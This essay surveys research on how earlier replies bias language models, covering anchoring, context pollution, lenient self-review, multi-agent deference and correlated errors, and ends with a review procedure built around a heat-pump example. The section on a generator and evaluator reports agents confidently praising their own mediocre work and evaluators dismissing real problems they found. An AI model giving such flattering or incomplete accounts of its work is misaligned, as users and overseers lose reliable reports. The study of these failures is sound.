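Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that anchoring depends heavily on what a model knows. The anchoring index for gpt-oss-120b was exactly zero on established facts and close to 1 on invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. Bose points out that the latter could be sensible, because the anchor was the only information the model had. Confidence also matters. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist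 an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

The price of a heat pump for a particular old house is uncertain, and a model can't recall it like the height of a mountain. Anchoring is therefore probably a bigger risk in this kind of advice than in factual questions.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) used questions closer to advice, taken from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. In a typical one, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The anchored version begins with the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" All seven models' answers moved towards the anchor, by an average of 0.163 of the scale, or about 16 percentage points of the budget. As with the fjords, a manager might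 reasonably take the question as a hint that 87% is under discussion.

In Kraishan's tests, more reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. This seems to contradict Huang, Bie and colleagues, who found the lowest rates of anchoring in their two reasoning models, but those models also differed from the others in size and training. Kraishan's comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, because each model answered with reasoning on and off. The evidence is still limited, because only five of the questions tested anchoring and these two models seldom reasoned for long. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

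### An earlier score

A model that reviews a proposal twice may see the first score when it gives the second. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a similar situation by having eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and listed a "prior score", which was actually a random number below 4.

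Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried to prevent the effect with one model on one task, but neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced it. They found a similar problem with human-labelled categories in company data. A wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgements to the wrong label.

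It is less clear that the grades show anchoring in the strict sense, where the size of the effect should depend on the number shown. When the researchers looked closely at GPT-4.1, showing it a failing score made a marked difference, but how low that score was mattered comparatively little. The models may instead have reacted to a sign that somebody had already rejected the text. The prompt didn't reveal that the score was random, so it was not foolish to give it some weight.

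The researchers also supplied the score themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a judge is influenced by its own scores. In the two-step test by Huang, Bie and colleagues, the user supplies the number 2,500 and the model answers "Higher". To see which mattered, Huang, Bie and colleagues swapped parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state between runs with and without the anchoring text. The number and the words "higher" and "lower" in the user's question clearly influenced the later estimate, while the model's own one-word answer had hardly any effect. They traced only six questions of this type, and the result may not hold for a long reply with reasons, prices and assumptions, which gives a model more to build on than a single word.

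### Replies that the model may not need

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having the earlier replies in the context helps a model write the next one. The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots, on subjects from mathematics and coding to business and creative writing, and had four models continue them from different versions of the history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one based on the full history.

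| History the model received | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User messages, with each reply cut to a one-sentence summary | Often better |
| Only the latest exchange | Often about as good |
| User messages, with each reply replaced by a placeholder | Quality somewhat lower, equally on topic |
| Nothing before the current message | Much worse |

The summaries did best and made the new replies about 25% shorter, because models with the full history tended to go over their earlier answers again. The users' messages help explain the results for shorter histories. In 36.4% of cases, a user's later message made sense on its own, such as a new question on an unrelated subject. Many other messages were specific enough for the model to start afresh from what the user had said.

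Despite the title, the replies in the main test came from the original conversations, not from the models being tested. In one of the two collections, those conversations were with ChatGPT. Most of the evidence is therefore off-policy. In a further test, the researchers fed each model's own replies back into the conversation, and the models often did about as well without the assistant messages as with the full history. So it seems unlikely that models got so little from the earlier replies only because someone else had written them.

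### Early guesses that persist

Earlier replies do the most harm when the model has answered too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete questions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that this lowered performance by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, even though the conversations lasted only about eight turns. As Huang, Choshen and colleagues summarise it, the main explanation is that models filled in missing details with assumptions and attempted a final solution before they had all the facts.

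In the heating example, a model might recommend a heat pump on the assumption that the house has a garden. If the user later mentions that it's a terraced house with no outside space, the model should start again. But with its first plan still in the context, it may only adjust that plan, for instance by suggesting a smaller unit.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues repeated the school arithmetic part of this experiment with the assistant's messages removed. The models recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The researchers found several ways in which earlier replies had misled the models on problems they now solved. In one case the model had invented a detail and kept using it, and in another it had built on faulty reasoning until it declared the problem impossible.

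This test favours removal, because the user's messages contain every fact needed for the answer. Deleting the assistant's side can't delete anything essential.

### Context pollution

Huang, Choshen and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, false facts and habits of style that spread from earlier replies into later ones. In their main example, a user asks for code that groups data using UMAP, a method for arranging complicated data on a simple map. Three messages later, the user writes "use t-SNE instead", naming another method for the same purpose. With its earlier code in the context, the model reused UMAP's distance setting (the Jaccard metric), and the new code had a bug. Without the earlier code, it wrote a correct version.

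The same thing could distort a comparison of heating systems. Suppose the model plans a heat pump around water at 45°C, which needs larger radiators, and the user then asks about a gas boiler. If the model carries the 45°C over, it will add the cost of new radiators to the boiler too, even though the boiler could run hotter and use the old ones. The model would then judge the boiler too harshly, even if it had no preference for its own advice.

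To estimate how common the problem is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread over 59 of the conversations. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was following the content or style of an earlier answer instead of the user's new instruction. Another 30 replies reused code wrongly, and 27 repeated a false fact. The researchers confirmed a subset of the flags by hand but don't give an error rate for the rest, so 14.3% is a rough figure.

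A long context can make any model less accurate, whatever it contains. To rule out length as the cause, for each of the 96 flagged replies of these three types, the researchers replaced the earlier assistant messages with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude flagged none of the new answers.

This is good evidence that length alone doesn't cause pollution, but the result was close to inevitable, because a model can't carry over a false fact that is no longer in the history. The researchers also don't describe rerunning the original history, and some of the flagged replies might have been free of pollution the second time simply because a model's output varies.

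They suggest that models may give extra weight to earlier assistant messages. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler text, saying that something had gone wrong "in my earlier replies". The apology shows that a model can accept text in its turn as its own work, but not that it relied on that text more than on other text. To test this, researchers could move the same faulty code into a user message and see whether the model copies it just as often. If it does, pollution comes from the content of the context, regardless of who seems to have written it.

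### The cost of deleting replies

Some messages make no sense without the model's earlier replies. In one of the real conversations, the user asked for references and then wrote that the second one was not working. A model given only the user's messages can't identify that reference. It also can't answer "What is wrong with your recommendation?" if the software has deleted the recommendation to keep it from influencing the criticism, unless the user pastes it back in.

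Deleting the assistant messages does even more damage when a model uses tools. When an agent looks up an account or restarts a device, the results appear only in its side of the conversation. *Agentic Context Management* found that every model's success rate on a test of such customer service tasks fell to 0% without those messages.

That paper, from November 2026, proposes a more selective method called AC3. Before each reply, a separate model called the analyser works in three steps:

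1. It reads only the user's messages and writes out what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier work with that description and notes what fits and what doesn't.
3. It adds these notes to the conversation or, if it has found a problem, replaces the conversation with the description and the work it judged correct.

For the old house, the analyser would record "terraced, no outside space" from the user's messages. It would then leave out the heat pump plan, because that plan relies on there being a garden.

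The researchers tested AC3 on questions split into pieces, as Laban and colleagues did. On programming tasks, AC3 raised the success rate from 15.8% with the full history to 64.4%. On three of the four kinds of task, it closed 55% to 84% of the performance gap between using the full history and using only the user's messages. On the fourth, it did better than using only the user's messages. The researchers had picked difficult cases, so the gains would probably be smaller on a random selection.

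Their most relevant finding is that accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than with no intervention when the analyser could see the assistant's messages while writing the description in the first step. Telling it to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. A model asked to check a conversation can therefore pick up the misreading it is supposed to find, even when told to ignore it.

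AC3 is less precise than its description suggests. On the split questions, its analyser found a problem in 94% to 99% of the turns it examined, so AC3 replaced the conversation almost every time. Along with the errors, it removed most of the correct facts that the researchers had planted in the assistant's messages. The researchers attribute the gain to the fresh description of the task, not to careful selection of what to keep. In the customer service test, AC3 avoided the collapse to 0%, but no version of it beat the full history. In ordinary conversations, one judging model preferred AC3's replies, but this preference depended on which model was judging.

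Huang, Choshen and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, for each message, whether the model needed its earlier replies. With the classifier, the model kept over 99% of the performance it had with the full history, but the text shrank by only 13%.

### Confidence over five turns

A model that keeps building on its own answer might also become surer of it, even if it learns nothing new. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, expected this to happen. Three models answered a question and then four follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" The measure is

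confidence drift = stated confidence at turn 5 − stated confidence at turn 1

As a control, the models also answered the same question five times in separate fresh conversations.

| Model | Drift within one conversation | Drift across fresh conversations | Drift within one conversation, open-ended questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.004 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | −0.006 | +0.026 |
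| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.002 | +0.004 |

Claude became significantly less confident, and the other two models showed no significant change. Nearly all of Claude's drop came from open-ended questions, where its confidence fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, all three models started at or near 100%, so they had little or no room to become more confident.

The evidence is weak. Each model answered only 15 questions, five of them open-ended. Claude's result has a *p*-value of .029, and if there were no real effect in any of the three models, at least one would reach that level about 8% of the time. The follow-ups were also not entirely neutral, because one asked what the model was most and least confident about, which invites doubts. Harshavardhan says the confidence figures came from this question, but the model received it only once per conversation, at a random point, so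 it is unclear how it could give a figure for both the first turn and the fifth.

Harshavardhan also reports changes in calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. In the control, Gemini's error fell from 0.327 on the first answer to 0.005 on the second, and Harshavardhan describes this as a natural improvement that a continuing conversation prevents. But the control used fresh conversations, so Gemini had no memory of the first attempt and could not have improved. A drop of that size probably comes from how the study scored the answers, and it makes the other calibration results hard to trust.

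The study still gives reason to doubt that a visible answer always makes a model more confident. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma became more confident when it saw a one-letter choice. Asking a model to elaborate may have the opposite effect, because a model that explains its reasons at length may also find problems with them.

### Copying, anchoring and commitment

Suppose the model first says that the heat pump will cost £12,000 and, ten messages later, says £12,500. It may have copied the earlier figure with a small change, been pulled towards it as it might be towards any number, or stuck to it because the figure was its own. The estimates may also be close only because the model knows roughly what heat pumps cost and gives similar answers each time. Asking for the estimate in fresh conversations shows how close the answers would be without any influence from the earlier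 figure.

Researchers can separate commitment from the other two by keeping the numbers the same and changing where they come from. For each source, they would insert a first estimate of £8,000 in some conversations and £16,000 in others, ask for a new estimate, and calculate the anchoring index. The figures below are invented.

| Source of the earlier estimate | Anchoring index |
|---|---|
| User's message, credited to another model | 0.30 |
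| Assistant's turn, credited to another model | 0.35 |
| Assistant's turn, presented as the model's own | 0.60 |

Here a number from anyone moves the new estimate by 30% of the difference between the anchors. Placing the number in the assistant's turn adds 5 percentage points, and making it appear to be the model's own adds another 25. Only those 25 points are evidence of commitment. If all three indices were about 0.30, copying or anchoring would be enough to explain the result. Khullar and colleagues apply the same logic in their multiple-choice test, which compares the model's real pick with other options in the same position.

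The index can't always distinguish copying from anchoring. Suppose the model would say £10,000 without any earlier figure, and each conversation runs ten times.

| What happens over ten runs | Average after £8,000 | Average after £16,000 | Index from averages | Index from medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate moves 40% of the way to the earlier figure | £9,200 | £12,400 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Four runs repeat the earlier figure and six ignore it | £9,200 | £12,400 | 0.4 | 0 |

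The first row shows anchoring and the second shows copying, but their averages are identical. The medians differ, but they would also mislead if the model copied in six runs out of ten, because the index would then jump to 1. Researchers therefore need to check whether the individual estimates cluster at exactly £8,000 or £16,000, which suggests copying, or show a general shift, which suggests anchoring.

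A planted figure may have less effect than one the model produced itself, as in the code tests by Khullar and colleagues. Researchers could instead ask for the first estimate many times and use the natural variation in the answers. If one run produced £9,000 and another £14,000, both figures would be the model's own. The researchers could then show the model each reply, with its full reasoning, once as its own work and once as another model's.

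## Separating review from generation

A user who distrusts the model's view of its own heat pump proposal can paste the proposal into a new conversation and ask for criticism there. Developers build the same separation into software by using one context for writing and another for reviewing. They hope to avoid the lenient ratings that models tend to give to work that appears in their own turn of a conversation.

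### What the reviewer loses

A fresh conversation contains the proposal but leaves out the model's argument for it, the assistant turn that marked it as the model's own, and the earlier choice that the model might otherwise stick to. Because all three are removed at once, a better review doesn't show which of them had made the earlier review worse.

A reviewer that sees only the proposal also misses useful information. If the user mentioned three messages ago that the house has no outside space, the reviewer can't point out that the outdoor unit has nowhere to go. (Trimming the conversation history carries a similar risk.) The reviewer may also object to things the user has already settled, such as a price well within the budget.

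A separate critic seems to work better when it receives the task requirements without the history of the agent's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested such critics on the work of coding agents. A critic that received the requirements and the agent's changes improved results by 21.2 points, compared with 13.2 for one that received the agent's whole working history. The gap shrank to about two points when the critics also had to inspect the output visually.

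Other systems use the same arrangement, though their builders offer less evidence for it. In *CoWriter* (2026), a writing assistant, the reviewer reads the document and a statement of the writing goal, but not the chat. *Danus* (2026), a system for mathematical research, gives its checker only a submitted proof and the facts that the proof cites. One of its theorems rests on 664 supporting facts, so if the checker let errors through, the results built on them would soon be worthless. A proof is unusually easy to review this way because everything that matters is on the page, whereas a heating proposal with no visible flaws can still be wrong for the house.

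### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original conversation with reviews in a fresh one. It used 10 Python programs, 10 technical documents and 10 presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, for a total of 150 errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each item three times under each of four conditions, producing 360 reviews.

Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that appear in the review).

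F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a review that reports four errors, two of them planted, has a precision of 50%. If the item contains five planted errors, the review's recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by listing every conceivable error, because its precision would be very low.

| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
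|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Self-review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation with the request | The item and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version put self-review at about 24.5% and reported a clear advantage for the fresh conversation. Song later found that in one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song dropped the run because nobody could confirm that the model had produced those descriptions. The fresh conversation's lead over a single self-review is no longer significant (*p* = 0.26), although it would be with that run included (*p*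 = 0.043).

The fresh conversation's lead over a second self-review has stronger statistical support (*p* = 0.004), but language may explain part of it, because the self-reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English. The model may review better in English. However, the program that matched reported faults to planted errors compared them with Korean text, so it may have undercounted the errors found by the English reviews. The results also varied a good deal between runs, with the fresh conversation scoring 37.2% in the first and 23.7% in the third.

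All the scores are modest. On average, a fresh review found 1.4 of the five planted errors and reported 3.1 other faults, which counted as false alarms even if some were real. The scores also depend on the matching program. In a later paper, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), fresh reviews had an F1 of 37.6% with an improved matcher, although the quality of the reviews had not changed.

Reviewers in other fields also miss many errors. The best system tested in *ProReviewer* (2026) found 27% of the errors planted in scientific papers, and the worst found 15%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 human peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. These results suggest that finding no errors in a review is only weak evidence that a proposal has none. They can't be used to compare people with models, because the errors differed in kind and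 difficulty.

Song's study has one author, and it used one model to produce the items and the planted errors and to review them. It supports the narrow advice to ask for a second review in a fresh conversation, but it doesn't establish that a fresh review beats an ordinary self-review. Reviewers that saw the original request scored lower, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057) and isn't a reason to withhold the user's constraints. A reviewer can often spot a bug or a wrong date without knowing what the user asked for, but it can't judge whether a heat pump fits the budget without knowing the budget.

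### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of building websites and applications with separate generator and evaluator agents. Agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. The engineer found this tendency strongest in design, where no test can determine whether a layout is good.

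Separating the evaluator from the generator did not by itself remove the leniency. Early evaluators found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, the engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's instructions. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

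Specific criteria helped. The engineer asked about a design's originality, coherence, technical execution and ease of use instead of whether it was beautiful, and supplied examples with detailed scores. For applications, the two agents agreed before each stage on what the finished work had to do, and one stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would.

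The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for a video game maker to a single agent and to the full system. The single agent's game did not respond to input. The full system produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. A later version, built around a newer model, produced a music program in about four hours for $124. Its evaluator detected that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

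The engineer reports one run of each system and judged the results personally, so this is practical experience rather than a controlled trial. The full system also had a planning agent that expanded the request into 16 features, so the evaluator alone can't explain the better game. The evaluator could also operate the program, which gave it evidence unavailable to a model rereading a heating proposal.

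With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the generator could already handle but remained useful on harder ones. Separate review can also be less expensive. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, review and the resulting revisions added 0% to 25% to the cost of the work.

### Sampling and voting

Sampling and voting takes the most common of several answers from a model, so it needs no reviewer. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for questions with a definite answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time.

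Voting over repeated samples can work even when a model is usually wrong. Suppose it gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% thinly over many wrong answers. The right answer then tends to win the vote. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems in its test.

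When a model reasons at length, its wrong answers are more likely to match each other. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote among samples could change the result. Still, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on the same mathematics set, with or without reasoning. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that gains from voting level off early on newer models, and recommends voting only for difficult problems.

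For the old house, a user could ask for a recommendation in each of ten fresh conversations. If nine favour a heat pump, the first recommendation was not a fluke of sampling. But all nine could rest on the same wrong assumption about the walls, and tallying the answers does not identify the recommendation's weaknesses.

### Checking facts without the draft

A model can also check a draft by answering questions about it without seeing it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model work in four steps:

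1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its facts.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

The model can do the third step with or without the draft in its context. The researchers compared the two by asking Llama 65B, now a very old model, for short biographies and scoring their factual accuracy automatically. The plain drafts scored 55.9. The score rose to 60.8 when the model answered the questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 when it answered each question in a separate context. Adding an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4, so the largest gain came from answering the questions without the draft and then checking the draft against the answers. The final biographies also contained fewer facts, an average of 12.3 compared with 16.6 in the drafts.

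Open questions, such as "Where was this person born?", also worked somewhat better than yes-or-no questions that already contained the claim. For the heating proposal, "What flow temperature do these radiators need?" is probably a better check than "Is 45°C enough for these radiators?"

None of this helps if the model doesn't know the fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on chemistry with four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and found no benefit. Plain self-critique did no better, and on one type of quantity it made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones. When software checked the claims against chemical databases and gave the model the correct value, errors in molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of that gain came from the two open models, because the other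 two already made few such errors. A manufacturer's data sheet could likewise supply the correct value for a heat pump's output.

### Hiding who wrote what

Some systems have several models discuss a question, with each one told which answers are its own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured what happens without those labels. In their main test, five copies of one model answered a question, and each then saw the answer of one other copy and answered again. For the cases where the two answers differed, they calculated

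- conformity, which is how often a copy adopts the other's answer, and
- obstinacy, which is how often it repeats its own.

Since the copies are identical, neither answer should be better on average, so without labels a model should adopt the other answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical questions with labels, Qwen-32B adopted the other answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points.

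Labels pushed models towards the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test, the opposite of what attachment to their own answers would have produced. Removing the labels reduced Qwen-32B's switches from right to wrong by 64.3% and its switches from wrong to right by only 14.9%, so it mainly reduced misplaced deference. Removing the labels did not always eliminate bias, as Llama-8B then leaned towards its own answers on the same medical questions.

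Deleting names may not hide authorship completely, because models can recognise their own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced a few words with synonyms and found that judges favoured their own answers less. When they made the two answers stylistically alike, the preference returned. A judge may also favour the content it would have chosen, and rewording does not remove that preference.

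### Using a different model

A different model is less likely to share the generator's habits. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models that judged answers to nine sets of problems. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of the answers a reviewer accepts are correct, the gain from review is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a reviewer in a different family (a separately developed line of models). Reviewers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled the ones they were judging.

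Some of this advantage may arise because a strong model that reviews other families is often reviewing weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Lu and colleagues also point out that recent reasoning models already check their own work as they go, which leaves less for a second check to find. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

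A reviewer that catches more errors can still be less useful if it also rejects more correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from another family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. The paper attributes this to the reviewer's ability, so a weak model from another company might not help.

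Combining reviews from different models looks promising. In a follow-up to Song's experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The same-model figures reuse Song's earlier records, which nobody can check against the model's raw output.

### Errors that both models miss

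A reviewer helps less when it misses the same flaws as the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of heating proposals contain a serious flaw and a reviewer catches 70% of these flaws. If the user fixes everything it catches, 6% of proposals remain flawed. Now suppose the generator and the reviewer both miss the same half of the flaws, perhaps because both overestimate how much heat old walls retain. Those flaws remain in 10% of proposals. The reviewer catches 70% of the other flaws, which leaves another 3%, so 13% of proposals remain flawed.

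In general, if *e* is the share of flawed proposals, *s* the share of flaws that both models miss and *c* the share of the others that the reviewer catches, then

remaining flaws = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) sets out a similar calculation that also allows for failed repairs. The table adds a second reviewer with the same blind spots as the first but otherwise unrelated mistakes.

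| Proposals still flawed | No shared blind spots | Half the flaws shared |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20% | 20% |
| After one reviewer | 6% | 13% |
| After two reviewers | 1.8% | 10.9% |

When blind spots are shared, adding reviewers cannot bring the share of flawed proposals below 10%. A formula by Polat and colleagues shows that false alarms increase this share. If the reviewer wrongly faults 10% of the sound proposals and revision spoils a quarter of those, another 2% of all proposals end up flawed, raising the total from 13% to 15%.

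Language models share many errors, even across companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the best available reviewer may also be one of the most similar to the model it reviews.

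Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. When nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

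Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the errors in two rough estimates correlated at 0.906 when they came from the same small model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula above, 30 estimates from different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Averaging several models' guesses at the cost of a heat pump would therefore be only slightly better than using one guess, and a single quote from an installer would probably help more.

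When several models answer the same question, often at least one is right, but the user can't tell which. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, while their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. The best single model reached 90.5%, but a user would have needed the answer key to identify it. In one mathematics collection, however, every model compared in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) failed the same 5.2% of problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8%.

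Song's paper contains a small example of a shared blind spot. Song had fresh sessions review the manuscript. The first found 15 errors but did not question the author names in the references, and a later session found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect ones. Confirming the correct names required checking the actual publications.

### A procedure for the old house

A user who wants a fair comparison of the heat pump and the boiler could combine these methods. No study has tested the whole procedure, but most of its steps have some evidence behind them.

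1. Write a brief. It should list the facts and limits the user has stated, such as the wall construction, radiator sizes, outside space, budget and how long the owner plans to stay. Taking these from the user's own messages keeps the model's assumptions out.

2. Generate the options separately. In one fresh conversation, the user gives a model the brief and asks for the best heat pump proposal. In another, the user asks for the best boiler proposal. Both requests should set the same headings and length. If the aim is to review the original recommendation, its wording should stay as it was, and the boiler proposal should match its level of detail.

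3. Remove the sources. The user deletes model names and phrases such as "my recommendation", calls the proposals A and B, and introduces them neutrally, for instance as "two proposals for the house described below".

4. Use one rubric. The reviewer gets the brief and the same questions for each proposal. How does the system's output compare with the heat loss? What other work does it need, and at what cost? Which stated limit does it come closest to breaking? For each objection, the reviewer gives a severity from 0 to 10 and names the fact behind it, or the measurement that would settle the matter. The rubric should also allow the answer "no serious fault".

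5. Vary the order. The reviewer first criticises each proposal in its own fresh conversation. It then compares the two, once with A first and once with B first. If the winner changes with the order, the user should treat the comparison as undecided. Each request is worth repeating a few times.

6. Bring in another model and some outside facts. A capable model from a different company can repeat steps 4 and 5. Agreement between the two is mildly reassuring. A heat-loss survey, a data sheet or an installer's quote can reveal errors that both models share.

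7. Compare with the original conversation. In separate copies of that conversation, the user asks the same rubric questions about each proposal and sets the answers beside the fresh ones.

Individual objections are more useful in the last step than total scores. Suppose the objection that the heat pump needs larger radiators appears repeatedly in the fresh reviews, rated 7 for severity, but is missing or rated 2 in the reviews from the original conversation. The user should then have someone check the radiators before ordering anything. An objection that appears only in the original conversation may have a simpler explanation, such as a fact missing from the brief. If so, the user can add the fact and run the fresh reviews again.
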